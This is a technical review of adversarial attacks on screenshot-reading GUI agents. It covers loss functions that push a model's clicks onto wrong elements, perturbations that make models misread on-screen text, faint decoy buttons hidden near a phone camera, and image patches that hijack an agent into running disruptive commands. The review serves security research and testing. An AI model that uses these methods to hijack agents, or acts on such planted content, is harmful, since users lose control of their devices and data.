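| OS-Atlas, high | 36.3% / 59.8% | 62.8% / 74.2% | 53.1% / 67.9% | 59.0% | 0.4% |
| UGround, high | 22.6% / 44.1% | 45.7% / 66.0% | 29.3% / 40.3% | 41.3% | 9.9% |
| SeeClick, low | 64.0% / 76.7% | 86.6% / 73.2% | 79.3% / 56.5% | 72.7% | 76.3% |
| OS-Atlas, low | 39.5% / 60.9% | 67.0% / 62.2% | 82.2% / 68.4% | 63.4% | 3.7% |
| UGround, low | 55.8% / 58.8% | 73.3% / 83.1% | 84.4% / 69.9% | 70.9% | 23.3% |

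At high resolution, icons were easier to disrupt than text on every platform in both models. The models were also less accurate on icons in clean screenshots, so their predictions for icons may be less certain to begin with. On low-resolution web pages, text was easier to disrupt than icons in all three models, perhaps because small print on a dense page is barely legible at that resolution.

Mobile text was the most robust at high resolution. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the simpler design of mobile interfaces, but element size is another possible explanation, because a click has to move further to miss a larger element. In the set of alternative targets that Ran and Zhao later drew from the same benchmark, the median element covered 1.4% of a mobile screen, 0.7% of a desktop screen and 0.4% of a web page.

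The targeted results vary far more. On OS-Atlas at high resolution, the 0.4% is five tasks out of 1,272. Zhao and colleagues suspect that bounding boxes are harder to control than points, which is reasonable, since the model must write four numbers instead of two. SeeClick's figure is above 90% on desktop and web screens. Resolution can't explain that gap, because OS-Atlas at the same pixel count reached only 3.7%. SeeClick's older base model and its coordinate format may both contribute. It writes coordinates as fractions that are as long in the corner as anywhere else, so it doesn't have to write unusually short numbers there.

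### Why low resolution helped the attacker

Zhao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often at low resolution, but they didn't test any explanation. For the untargeted attack on OS-Atlas, the higher rate may need little explanation because it results from the relative measure.

The other comparisons are more reliable. UGround lost roughly 35 points of accuracy at high resolution and 49 at low. The targeted rates also rose, from 5 tasks to 43 for OS-Atlas and from 106 to 269 for UGround. These rates count all tasks, so a low clean score can't inflate them in the same way.

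This is a little surprising, because a screenshot of 200,000 pixels gives the attacker about a tenth as many numbers to alter as one of 1920 × 1080, and on the weighted-sum account of adversarial perturbations, fewer numbers should mean a weaker attack. One possible explanation is that each element occupies fewer visual tokens in the smaller image, so the attacker has much less to corrupt. In OS-Atlas and UGround, a token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so the small image yields about 256 tokens and the large one about 2,700. An element that fills 0.8% of the screen gets about 2 tokens in the small image and 21 in the large one.

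Another possibility is that the model is less sure of its answer before the screenshot is perturbed, so a smaller perturbation is enough to change it. *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (2025) introduced a score for how well a model's probabilities over coordinates reflect the fact that neighbouring numbers mean neighbouring places, and proposed it as a measure of uncertainty. If uncertainty is the cause, tasks with poor scores on the clean screenshot should fail first. A fair test would include only tasks that the model solves at both resolutions.

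### From digits to clicks

MissClick (Ran and Zhao, August 2026) starts from the observation that neither of these objectives accounts for how far a wrong digit moves the click. Changing 437 to 537 moves the click by 100 units and changing it to 438 moves it by one, but cross-entropy treats each change as one wrong token. *Regress, Don't Guess* (Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues, 2024) had already criticized the use of cross-entropy in training language models because, when the right digit is 2, the loss is not generally lower for a 3 than for a 9.

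A small coordinate error does not help the attacker. An element that covers 0.8% of the screen and is as wide as it is high in coordinate units measures about 89 units across. If the model normally clicks the centre, changing the ones digit cannot move the click outside the element. The tens digit has to change by at least five, while any change to the hundreds digit is enough. An attack that changes only the final digits makes the model's text wrong, but the click still lands on the correct element.

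Ran and Zhao therefore want a loss that measures distance on the screen. The difficulty is that the written digits are discrete, so they replace each digit with an average:

1. Feed the model an answer that contains the correct coordinates. At each digit's position, take the model's scores for the ten digits 0 to 9 and convert them into probabilities that add up to one. Call the probability of digit v at position j pⱼ(v).
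2. Compute the average digit at that position, Dⱼ = 0·pⱼ(0) + 1·pⱼ(1) + … + 9·pⱼ(9).
3. Put the averages back together by place value. For a three-digit coordinate, the soft coordinate is C = 100·D₁ + 10·D₂ + D₃. In general, position j of an m-digit number has the weight 10^(m−j).

Suppose the correct coordinate is 437 and the model gives 100% probability to the 3 and the 7. For the hundreds digit, it gives 90% to 4 and 10% to 8, which averages 4.4. The soft coordinate is 440 + 30 + 7 = 477. The model would still write 437, but the soft coordinate has already moved by 40, and it moves a little with every small change in the pixels, which gives PGD the slope it needs.

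For UGround, the two soft coordinates X and Y form a soft click directly. For OS-Atlas, which writes a box, the soft click is the centre of the soft box. The untargeted attack, MissClick-U, then maximises the squared distance from the correct click (x, y):

(X − x)² + (Y − y)²

The targeted attack, MissClick-T, drops the average and goes back to the probabilities of particular digits. If tⱼ is the digit that the attacker wants at position j and wⱼ is its place value, the attack minimises

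−Σ wⱼ · log pⱼ(tⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

over all the digits of all the coordinates. In a three-digit number the weights are 100, 10 and 1, so about 90% of the total weight sits on the hundreds digit and less than 1% on the ones digit.

Both ingredients resemble methods from research on teaching language models to handle numbers. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) proposed a training loss that grows with the distance between the predicted and correct digits. That loss gives earlier digits more weight and also rebuilds an approximate whole number from soft digits and powers of ten, as *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) explains. Those methods change the model to improve the numbers it writes, whereas MissClick changes only the picture, to make them worse.

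The digit losses cover only the digits, so they don't control where a number ends. If the target coordinate is 62, the attack raises the probability of a 6 followed by a 2, but the model could still add a third digit and produce a number between 620 and 629. The first digit of 62 also gets a weight of only 10, even though writing a three-digit number instead would be a large error.

### Why the two goals need different losses

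It would be tidier to use the soft coordinate for both goals, pushing it away from the right place in one case and pulling it towards the target in the other. Ran and Zhao show with a single digit why pulling can fail. Let the target digit be 5, and suppose the model gives a probability of 0.48 to the digit 1, 0.16 to 8 and 0.36 to 9. The average is

0.48 × 1 + 0.16 × 8 + 0.36 × 9 = 0.48 + 1.28 + 3.24 = 5.

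The soft measure gives a distance of zero for this digit, so the loss is at its minimum and its slope is zero. But the model writes the most likely digit, which is 1, and gives the target digit, 5, no probability at all. In the hundreds place, this error puts the click 400 units from the target. Zausinger and colleagues had found the same problem in training, where a model that splits its probability evenly between 0 and 8 has zero loss if the right answer is 4.

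The digit loss avoids this problem because it falls only when the target digit becomes more likely. With the probabilities above, the loss would be very large, so PGD would keep adjusting the screenshot.

Pushing away is mathematically different. The squared distance is a bowl-shaped (convex) function of the probabilities, so its minimum can be where several digits share the probability, but its maximum is where a single digit has all of it. If the correct digit is 1, the average reaches 9 only when the model puts all the probability on 9, and it then writes 9. Before that point, the average can still mislead. With the same probabilities as before and a correct digit of 1, the average has moved by four but the model still writes 1. Further rounds fix this, since the loss keeps rising as probability moves from 1 to 9.

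Reversing the digit loss to make the correct digits unlikely is less suited to untargeted attacks. The loss on a digit grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so PGD can keep increasing the loss on a digit that is already wrong. The loss is also the same whether a 4 turns into a 5 or a 9.

A middle way may be possible for targeted attacks. Zausinger and colleagues avoided that problem with a loss that averages each digit's distance from the target instead of the digits themselves. In the example with a target of 5, the loss is 0.48 × 4 + 0.16 × 3 + 0.36 × 4 = 3.84, and it reaches zero only when the model puts all its probability on 5. Ran and Zhao acknowledge that MissClick-T doesn't distinguish near misses from distant ones within a digit position, and they leave losses that do to future work.

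### How the objectives compare

Ran and Zhao tested every objective at 16/255 for 100 steps, with the same random seed and the same sets of solved tasks. For the targeted tests, 769 tasks remained for OS-Atlas and 801 for UGround.

| Objective | OS-Atlas, untargeted | UGround, untargeted | OS-Atlas, targeted | UGround, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the whole answer | 37.91% | 27.07% | 13.13% | 15.61% |
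| Distance between image embeddings | 58.45% | 42.21% | – | – |
| Digit loss, equal weights | 43.88% | 26.98% | 35.24% | 50.69% |
| Digit loss, place weights | 62.65% | 53.87% | **44.86%** | **62.67%** |
| Soft-coordinate distance | **75.07%** | **72.93%** | 15.73% | 27.59% |

The soft coordinate is the best of the five for untargeted attacks and among the worst for targeted ones, as the worked example suggests. Its failures also resemble the example. When the soft-coordinate attack missed its target on UGround, the median soft click was about 7% of the screen's side length from the target, but the median probability of the target digits, weighted by place, was only 0.15.

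The table also shows that attacks on the written answer can be stronger than the embedding attack if they use a better-suited loss. Cross-entropy on the whole answer does worse than the embedding attack, as it did on photographs, but the soft-coordinate loss does better by 17 and 31 points.

In the targeted columns, place weighting adds about 10 points on OS-Atlas and 12 on UGround. Restricting the loss to digits, with equal weights, gets less attention but improves on the whole-answer loss by 22 points on OS-Atlas and 35 on UGround. The reason seems clear for OS-Atlas, whose answer repeats the instruction before giving the box, so many of the tokens in the whole-answer loss have nothing to do with location. That explanation is less convincing for UGround, whose answer contains little besides the coordinates.

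Zhao and colleagues also used whole-answer cross-entropy, and hit their corner target on OS-Atlas in 0.4% of tasks. Ran and Zhao used essentially the same loss with real elements as targets and reached 13%. Their filtering for solved tasks can't explain so large a difference, since OS-Atlas solved 84% of the tasks. Much of the model's apparent resistance to targeted attacks probably came from using a corner as the target.

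Untargeted attacks again succeeded least often on mobile screens, at about 64% on both models, compared with 78% to 85% on desktop and web. For targeted attacks, mobile was the hardest platform on OS-Atlas (37.28%) but the easiest on UGround (66.76%).

### Smaller budgets and fewer steps

Ran and Zhao repeated the attacks at 4/255 and 8/255 on fixed samples of 300 tasks. Filtering left between 249 and 274 tasks for each published percentage, so chance alone could shift each figure by about six percentage points.

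| Attack and model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MissClick-U, OS-Atlas | 54.62% | 69.88% | 75.90% |
| MissClick-U, UGround | 54.34% | 64.53% | 74.72% |
| MissClick-T, OS-Atlas | 24.91% | 40.15% | 46.47% |
| MissClick-T, UGround | 34.67% | 55.84% | 66.06% |

When the perturbation budget is cut from the usual 16/255 to 4/255, MissClick-U still moves more than half of the clicks. On UGround, this is a higher success rate than the embedding attack reached at 16/255, which was 39.25% on this sample. On OS-Atlas, the two were level at about 55%. The smaller budget reduces the success of targeted attacks more, by nearly half. Even so, MissClick-T at 4/255 was more successful than whole-answer cross-entropy at 16/255 on both models.

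MissClick is also faster, needing only 10 to 30 steps to match what the older objectives achieved in 100. A tester who runs the embedding attack for 100 steps and reports the result as the model's worst case therefore overestimates the model's robustness, and uses several times as many steps as needed to get that result.

### Text, icons and the unforced answer

Targeted attacks on OS-Atlas succeeded more often when the user had asked for an icon (162 of 300, or 54.0%) than for text (183 of 469, or 39.0%). On UGround the rates were 65.0% for icons and 61.1% for text, a difference small enough to be chance. The OS-Atlas difference is in the same direction as the earlier embedding results at high resolution. These results don't show that text buttons are safe, since even the lowest of the four success rates was 39.0%.

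Place weighting works by giving up accuracy in the last digit of a coordinate to gain accuracy in the earlier digits. On OS-Atlas, it raised the average probability of the target digit from 0.82 to 0.92 in the hundreds place and from 0.67 to 0.73 in the tens place, but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.18 in the ones place. UGround showed the same pattern. An error of a few units usually doesn't matter because the click only has to land inside the target element.

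However, these probabilities come from teacher forcing, while Ran and Zhao counted successes from answers the model generated freely. On OS-Atlas, the target digit was the most likely one in 96% of hundreds places under teacher forcing, but it appeared in only 58% of them in free generation. For UGround, the figures were 90% and 77%.

A likely reason is that early errors carry over into later digits. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each digit from the attacker's preceding digits. When it generates its own answer, it may start with a number that belongs to the real element and then complete the box to match. This can happen in any of the four numbers OS-Atlas outputs, which may be why it is harder to redirect than UGround. In failed attacks on OS-Atlas, the median soft click under teacher forcing was about 2% of the screen's side length from the target, but the real click landed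 about half a side length away. Failures on UGround more often involved problems during the optimisation itself.

The loss curve is not a reliable way for testers to count successes. An attacker might also do better by optimising against the answers the model actually writes, so 44.86% on OS-Atlas is best read as a lower bound on what this kind of access allows.

### Where the results apply

Both models that MissClick attacks have about seven billion parameters, come from Qwen2-VL and write coordinates one digit at a time. Other models would need a different loss. Zausinger and colleagues note that some language models, including LLaMA 3, store multi-digit numbers as single tokens, which breaks the digit-by-digit average. Agents that pick a labelled element write no coordinates, and place values don't help there because the difference between labels 21 and 22 doesn't measure distance on the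 screen. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* that the same label can belong to a different element when the page reloads.

Any replication needs care with the image size. Ran and Zhao's settings give a maximum of 1024 "pixels", which can't be literal. It probably means 1,024 blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, or about 800,000 pixels in total. The accuracies of 84% and 88% on unaltered screenshots fit that reading, since OS-Atlas scored only 45% at the earlier study's low resolution.

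All the MissClick figures above also assume that the attacker has white-box access and that the altered screenshot reaches the model unchanged. The success rate drops sharply on a model with different weights, and after ordinary JPEG compression or blurring. A website's owner comes closest to being able to alter so many pixels. *WebInject* (2025) describes a page whose code adds a perturbation to what the browser displays.

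Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Ran and Zhao measured whether people notice the changes. Zhao and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible based only on the budget. Ran and Zhao print two screenshots at all three budgets and acknowledge that the pictures don't settle the question. At 16/255, a user may well see speckle on the white background of a form. At 4/255, a white pixel can drop only to 251, which is much harder to spot. The figures for the smallest budget may therefore matter more in practice than the headline figures. A simple experiment could measure how much more by asking people to tell clean screenshots from altered ones at each budget.

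## Making a model misread text on the screen

An agent can click exactly on the button it chose and still be wrong because the model misread the label. Misread text can also do harm when every click is correct. For example, an agent that mistakes $19 for $79, or one recipient's name for another's, may then press the correct "Confirm" button. How an attacker could cause such an error depends on which part of the system reads the text.

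### Two routes from pixels to words

Some agents run a separate program for optical character recognition (OCR), for instance in the screen parser behind set-of-marks, and pass its output to the VLM as a written list. An OCR error then reaches the VLM as typed text, with nothing to mark it as doubtful. In *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V 112 tasks of picking the number of a described element, and adding the list to the numbered picture raised its accuracy from 70.5% to 93.8%. Other agents use OCR more narrowly. *Agent S2* (2025) uses it to find where a passage of text starts and ends, and *AppCopilot* (2025), a phone agent, uses the boxes OCR finds to correct the model's coordinates.

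Agents without a separate OCR program have no transcript of the text on the screen, so the VLM reads that text from the same visual tokens it uses for icons and layout.

A perturbation aimed at an OCR program has to change a whole sequence of characters. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, explain how this works in Tesseract, a widely used open-source program. Tesseract cuts the page into lines, rescales each line and runs a neural network along it. About every three pixels, the network gives a probability for each possible character. A decoder then merges repeats and deletes blanks, so that "c, a, a, blank, t, t" becomes "cat". Many such strings collapse into the same word, and the word's probability is the sum of theirs. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

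c · (−log P(target text)) + ‖x′ − x‖²,

where x is the original image and c sets the balance between getting the target text and keeping the change small. Every character has to come out right, and so does the length. A change that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally", because the network reads each letter in the context of its line.

An attacker can raise the probability of each token in a chosen answer from a VLM, as in the targeted click attacks, or change the features that the language model receives. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, compared the two methods on Qwen3-VL, using photographs of objects. Their feature attack pushes each visual token towards the token at the same position in a target image. They counted an attack as successful only if the model, in reply to separate questions, named the new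 object, confirmed its presence and denied that the old one was there. At a budget of 4/255, the feature attack succeeded on 38.2% of image pairs. The answer-based attack stayed at around 24% even at 16/255, largely because the model still reported the old object when asked about it. Text may behave differently from objects, but testing a text attack with a single question could be misleading in the same way, because a model that gives the attacker's word in reply to one question may give the real word in reply to the next.

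### Why a few pixels can change a word

"Hire" and "fire" differ by one letter, which may be a few dozen pixels on a screen, while a photograph of a dog contains far more evidence that it shows a dog.

Shrinking a screenshot lowers the contrast of thin text, so an attacker can remove a larger share of what remains. At full size, a black vertical stroke one pixel wide on a white background has a contrast of 255 levels. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can reduce this to 223, a loss of one-eighth, by lightening the stroke and darkening the background. Shrinking the screenshot from 1920 to 448 pixels wide, as SeeClick does, blends the stroke with its white neighbours. If the resizing simply averages them, the contrast is about 60 levels without an attack and about 40 with the same attack budget, a loss of one-third. Models that accept larger images avoid much of this effect.

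VLMs also tend to replace odd text with a more likely word. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 systems to transcribe pages on which about 5% of the characters had been altered. When the inner letters of English words were scrambled, the two traditional OCR programs and the VLM Gemini-3-Flash never restored the original word. Qwen3.5-4B restored 27% of the scrambled words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a VLM specialised for documents, restored 59%. In a closer study of Qwen3-VL-4B, the model rewrote up to 10% of words with four to six letters, the length of labels such as "Send", "Save" and "Delete", and none with more than seven. Its error rate on unaltered words also rose to 7.3 times its rate on clean pages, so a tester who perturbs one label should check how the model reads the labels around it.

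The surroundings of a word influence how a model reads it. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, generated 781 pictures of misspelled signs and labels in scenes that suggested the normal spelling. The 15 VLMs they tested returned the normal spelling in 8% to 59% of cases. Blurring the text raised GPT-5.5's rate from 19% to 40%, and greying out everything around the text cut GPT-5.2's from 30% to 11%. None of these pictures were screenshots, but the same effect could help or hinder an attacker on a screen. If a dialog usually offers "Save" and "Cancel", the context helps the model read a damaged "Save" correctly. An unusual file name has no such context, and the model may misread it as a more common one even without an attack. Studies of misread text therefore need a control with blur as well as one with noise.

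### From Tesseract to vision-language models

In early experiments, Song and Shmatikov rendered 120 pairs of similar-looking words with opposite meanings in 16 font styles and computed changes meant to make Tesseract output the opposite word. This worked for 79% to 97% of the words, depending on the font, and for at least 90% in 14 of the 16 styles. In one email, they changed the transcription of "increase" to "decrease" in two places, which reversed the meaning of the message. They also fed altered film reviews to programs that classify text as positive or negative. On reviews that the programs had classified correctly before the attack, accuracy fell to 5% in one collection and to zero in another.

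The attacker in these experiments had full access to the OCR system, including its weights. One altered word was still misread after being printed and scanned, but changes large enough for that generally made Tesseract reject the image as too noisy. The method penalises the total change to the image instead of capping the change to each pixel, so the results don't correspond to any value of ε.

Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, applied the attack to Pix2Struct and Donut, two models that answer questions about documents without a separate OCR step. They used 1,000 invoices with five questions each and tried to force a stock reply such as "Unclear". When they changed the full page to target a single question, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against Pix2Struct with a budget of 8/255, and just under 80% of the time against Donut with a budget of 32/255.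 They then limited the changes to a square in the bottom-right corner, with sides 15% of the page's shorter dimension, and raised the budget to 96/255. The attack still succeeded nearly every time against Pix2Struct, but less than 20% of the time against Donut.

Forcing two answers at once with these attacks almost never worked on Donut, and the answers to other questions about the same invoice mostly stayed the same. That would suit a forger who wants to change only one amount, but the forger has to know the question in advance. It is also unclear whether the models misread anything. Where the corner square covers none of the relevant text, it can't have changed the shape of the letters, so the attack must have changed the answer in some other way.

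Attacks are much weaker without access to the model's weights. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM built to transcribe documents, using only the text it returned. They sent pairs of randomly altered pages and compared the outputs to estimate which changes helped, with at most 181 queries per page. They counted an attack as successful if almost nothing in the new transcript matched the old one. The attack failed on all nine test pages at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and attempts to substitute chosen text on other test pages left the output unchanged. On a separate demonstration page, the model got stuck in a loop and its transcript grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411. One obstacle is that rounding pixel values and saving the page as a JPEG can erase the small differences that the method relies on. Nine pages are too few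 to show that the model is safe, but garbling a transcript appears easier than replacing a line with chosen text.

None of the studies reviewed here tests whether a faint change can make a VLM read "Decline" as "Accept" and click it, which is the case that matters most for a GUI agent. Song and Shmatikov came closest by making Tesseract read one word as another, but Tesseract isn't a VLM and their test didn't involve clicking. In the click attacks described earlier, text targets were usually somewhat harder than icons, but those studies recorded only where the click landed, not how the model read the label. Any success rate for misread buttons would currently be a guess. A direct test would alter only the label's pixels, ask the model to transcribe the label in one run and click it in another, and repeat both runs with blur and random noise.

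### DualTAP: making private text unreadable

A perturbation that hides text from a model can also protect the user. In *DualTAP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a phone agent that sends its screenshots through a router, a service that forwards requests to various companies' models. The router forwards the requests correctly but also runs its own VLM on the screenshots to collect names, numbers and other personal information. DualTAP is a small neural network on the phone that alters each screenshot before the phone sends it, without changing the user's own display.

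The network has two objectives. For ordinary questions about the screen, it should keep the correct answers likely; for questions about personal information, it should make them unlikely. If L_ordinary and L_private are the sums of −log P(correct answer) over the two kinds of question, training minimises

α · L_ordinary − β · L_private,

with both weights set to 1. To decide where to put the changes, DualTAP measures how strongly each pixel affects each loss, subtracts the ordinary effect from the private one and keeps only the positive values. All of this uses one small open model, InternVL3.5-2B, so protection against any other model depends on transfer.

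Zhang and colleagues collected more than 500 screenshots from ten phone apps and inserted over 1,000 invented personal details. They trained on 80% of the screenshots and tested on the rest. They counted a private detail as leaked if the model's answer had a match score above 0.6.

| Model | Ordinary questions answered correctly, before → after | Private details leaked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
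| InternVL3.5-8B | 83% → 83% | 96.2% → 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89% → 88% | 97.1% → 32.9% |
| GPT-5 | 93% → 91% | 97.1% → 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% → 87% | 96.7% → 57.6% |
| Holo1.5-7B | 70% → 69% | 94.8% → 17.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 80% → 67% | 93.8% → 34.8% |

On average, leakage fell from about 96% to 31.7%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 83.7% to 80.8%. (The abstract reports a 31.6-point reduction in leakage, but in the table the reduction is about 64 points, and 31.6% is roughly the leakage that remained.) Two models did worse than these averages. Gemini still extracted more than half of the private details, and UI-TARS, which is built for operating interfaces, lost 13 points of accuracy.

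DualTAP let each pixel value change by up to 128/255, eight times the usual limit, so a mid-grey pixel could become anything from black to white. The user never sees the altered copy, so visible changes don't matter, but the results provide little evidence about faint changes. With a limit of 64/255, scores for leaked information were still roughly 80% to 100%.

A more basic limit is that the router and the agent's own model receive the same picture. DualTAP can only mislead them on some kinds of question and not others, so the agent is also likely to fail at a task that needs the hidden phone number. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a router that adapts, for example by training its model on protected screenshots. Because the test screens came from the same ten apps as the training screens, protection could be worse on an unfamiliar app.

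### Text that the agent reads and the user misses

*When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of attack, in which the model correctly reads words on the screen that the user doesn't notice. The attacker publishes the app and adds fixed content before release, without knowing what users will ask their agents to do. For agents that work from screenshots, the app shows a decoy button at the top of the screen, in the area around the front camera, with text on either side. On suitable phones the camera hardware partly covers the button, but a screenshot contains all of it. The text makes a false claim, such as that a feature is locked, and presents the button as the way to fix it.

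The colour of this text differs from its background by only 12 levels, which is less than the usual budget of 16/255. A perturbation within that budget can therefore still contain readable words.

Of 186 people who looked at a screenshot of an altered app, 88.7% reported nothing unusual and none mentioned the faint text. After learning where to look, 37.1% still couldn't see it. Nine other people used the app on their own phones. None noticed the text, and only two could faintly make it out once they knew where it was.

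The main experiment covered 546 tasks in 13 apps, with five agents and three language models. In the simulated version, Li and colleagues inserted the changes directly into the agent's input. In the real version, they built the changes into working apps and ran those apps on phones or emulators. The agent clicked the decoy in 77.4% of simulated cases and 67.2% of real ones.

Three of the five agents read accessibility text instead of screenshots, so the attack altered that text for them. For the two agents that use screenshots, the published attack success rates average 74% in simulation and 67% in real apps for AppAgent, and 92% and 84% for M3A. The drop from simulation to real apps may be larger than these figures suggest, because a simulated attack had to capture the agent's first action, while an attack in a real app could succeed at any of five steps.

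Where these two agents had a lower rate in the real app, it was usually (63.8% of cases) because the agent didn't pick up the added content, for instance because its contrast or size had changed. In another 18.8%, the agent read the content but still chose a legitimate button. More reasoning did not protect AutoDroid, which reads accessibility text and was the only agent tested for this effect. On tasks that the real apps supported, the decoy's success rate rose from 43.3% with minimal reasoning to 79.1% with the most. Li and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to treat the false claim as evidence.

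## Perturbing a single image on the page

A seller uploading a product photo or a social media user posting an image controls fewer pixels than the attacker in the whole-screenshot tests. The uploader also can't tell what the next user will ask for, what else will be on the screen or, often, where on the page the image will appear. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from how many of these unknowns the tests included.

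### A mask, whole numbers and many screens

The attacker can keep the same loss as before and add a mask. Suppose s is the screenshot, δ is the perturbation, and M is a grid with a 1 for every pixel value inside the picture and a 0 everywhere else. The model then receives s + M·δ, so only the picture changes. On the weighted-sum account, perturbing a picture that fills a fifteenth of the screen gives the attacker about a fifteenth of the influence that perturbing the whole screen would. The actual reduction may be smaller, because the visual tokens of one picture can influence every word the model generates.

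Image files also store pixel values as whole-number levels, while PGD computes fractions. Aichberger and colleagues round the perturbation after every step, which works only if the steps are large enough, since rounding undoes any change smaller than half a level. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, round only once, when they save the file. As a result, some pixels change by 9/255, over the limit of 8/255. Either method is sound if the tester scores the saved file rather than the unrounded image.

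The larger change is that one picture has to work for many requests and many screens. With 12 requests p₁ to p₁₂ and 12 screenshots s₁ to s₁₂, the attacker looks for the single δ that minimises

(1/144) · Σᵢ Σⱼ L(pᵢ, sⱼ + M·δ, y),

where y is the output that the attacker wants and L is the loss for one pair. Computing all 144 gradients at every step would be slow, so the attacker draws a few pairs at random, takes a step that helps on average, and draws again. Changes that help on one screenshot and hurt on the others tend to cancel out, while those that help on most of them build up. If the picture can also appear in different places, the attacker has to move the mask around during training as well.

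### Malicious Image Patches

Aichberger and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment with 154 tasks in 12 domains, such as web browsing, text editing and system settings. Their agent used the 11-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open VLM from Meta, and set-of-marks from OmniParser. They put the altered picture, which they call a Malicious Image Patch, in either the desktop background or a post on the social network Bluesky.

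The patch measured 1000 × 1000 pixels on the desktop and 900 × 900 in the post, on a screenshot of 3239 × 2159. That is about 14% and 12% of the screen, so the "one-seventh" usually quoted for both slightly overstates the second. The limit on the perturbation was 25/255, but on the desktop it was reduced towards the edges of the patch to hide the seam. The average limit on the desktop was only about 3/255, so that attack changed the picture much less than the 25/255 figure suggests.

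Each of the two targets was a complete text output that the agent's software would execute unchanged. One disrupts the computer and the other opens a website that the user didn't ask for. Aichberger and colleagues specified the entire output because they found that a compromised agent often failed to write a working program when left to work out the steps itself. This made the targets long, at 33 tokens in one case and 52 in the other, and the researchers counted only exact matches as successes.

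The researchers stopped the optimisation when the model gave every target token a probability above 99%. That is enough to produce the whole target output every time with greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most likely token, but sampling may sometimes produce a different output. If each of 33 tokens had a probability of exactly 99%, the full sequence would appear in about 72% of samples.

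The screen parser has no usable gradient, so Aichberger and colleagues handled it separately. They ran it on the clean screenshot, treated its numbered boxes as fixed and placed the patch where no box crossed it. They checked at intervals that the parser still drew no box there. If it had, they would have returned to the last valid version and tried a slightly different direction, but this never happened. They also replaced the resizing step with an approximation that has a gradient, so that the optimisation accounted for the screenshot being shrunk.

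#### One screenshot or many

They first made patches for one request on one screenshot, then for all 144 combinations of 12 requests and 12 screenshots. They held back another 12 requests and 12 screenshots for testing. The table gives the range across the two settings and two targets, first with greedy decoding and then with sampling at temperature 1.0, which follows the model's own probabilities.

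| Test | Patch made for one pair | Patch made for 144 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and screens used to make it | 100% / 100% | 100% / 90–93% |
| Unseen requests, same screens | 57–100% / 31–66% | 100% / 87–94% |
| Unseen screens | 0% / 0% | 100% / 75–90% |
| Unseen screens, different parser | – | 40–98% / 24–71% |

(In the last two rows, the patches made for 144 pairs also faced unseen requests.)

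On the desktop, moving only the icons around the picture reduced the attack's success to zero, while a new request often did not. Moving the icons changes the parser's boxes and its written list as well as the pixels, and a patch made for one screenshot can come to depend on all of these.

Making the patch robust took much more computation. The single-pair patches took 600 steps on the desktop and 3,000 on the social network. The robust patches took 20,000 and 28,000 steps, with eight pairs in each step, so they needed about 270 and 75 times as many passes through the model. An attacker does this computation once for each picture and can then post the picture as often as the site allows.

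The 100% success rate on unseen screens was measured only with the patch at the same pixels. On the desktop, icons never covered it, and on the social network its post always came first in the feed, with only the posts below it changing. Each figure also comes from one patch tested on 12 new screens. Counting each screen once, 12 out of 12 successes are consistent with a true rate as low as about 74%.

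#### Another parser and later steps

To test a different screen parser, Aichberger and colleagues replaced OmniParser with GroundingDINO, which detects objects, and the OCR program Tesseract. This changed which elements received boxes and how the written list described them. With greedy decoding, the patches' success rates on unseen requests and screens ranged from 40% to 98%. The change of parser hurt the two desktop patches much more on new screens, where their success rates were 60% and 42%, compared with 78% and 69% on the original screens. New requests changed the rates by no more than four points.

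An agent may also encounter the picture partway through a task, when its input includes a record of earlier steps. In a second test, the agent started from an empty desktop and had to summarise the latest posts on the social network. It reached the site in one to ten steps, except at temperature 1.0, where it got lost in four out of five runs. The researchers then pasted the patch into the 24 social media screenshots and let the agent continue.

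With greedy decoding, the first target appeared in 100% of cases on the screens used to make the patch and 67% on new ones. For the second target, the figures were 61% and 42%. Both patches had worked on every new screen at the first step of a task, so adding a history of earlier actions reduced success by a third for one patch and by more than half for the other. Training on screens with such histories might recover some of this loss. The test also pastes the patch into a screenshot, which skips the site's own handling of the image, so it is less complete than having the agent load a page that contains the patch.

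Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers if agents became as common as chatbots. They add that a hijacked agent might repost the picture and spread the attack, though they didn't test this. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the picture reaches agents running a model it was made for. The success rates of zero in some of their tests suggest how quickly the rate can fall when the surroundings differ from those the attacker prepared for. Liu and colleagues report in *AgentHijack* that their trained image stopped working when they moved it to nearby positions.

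### An earlier route through the captioner

In 2024, some web agents received the screenshot along with a short caption for every picture on the page. A small open model often wrote these captions, even when the main VLM was closed and commercial. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, attacked this captioner. Their loss raises the probability that the captioner describes the picture in words the attacker chose. Because the captioner sees each picture on its own, the attacker can ignore the page layout, the picture's position and the user's request, which made later attacks laborious.

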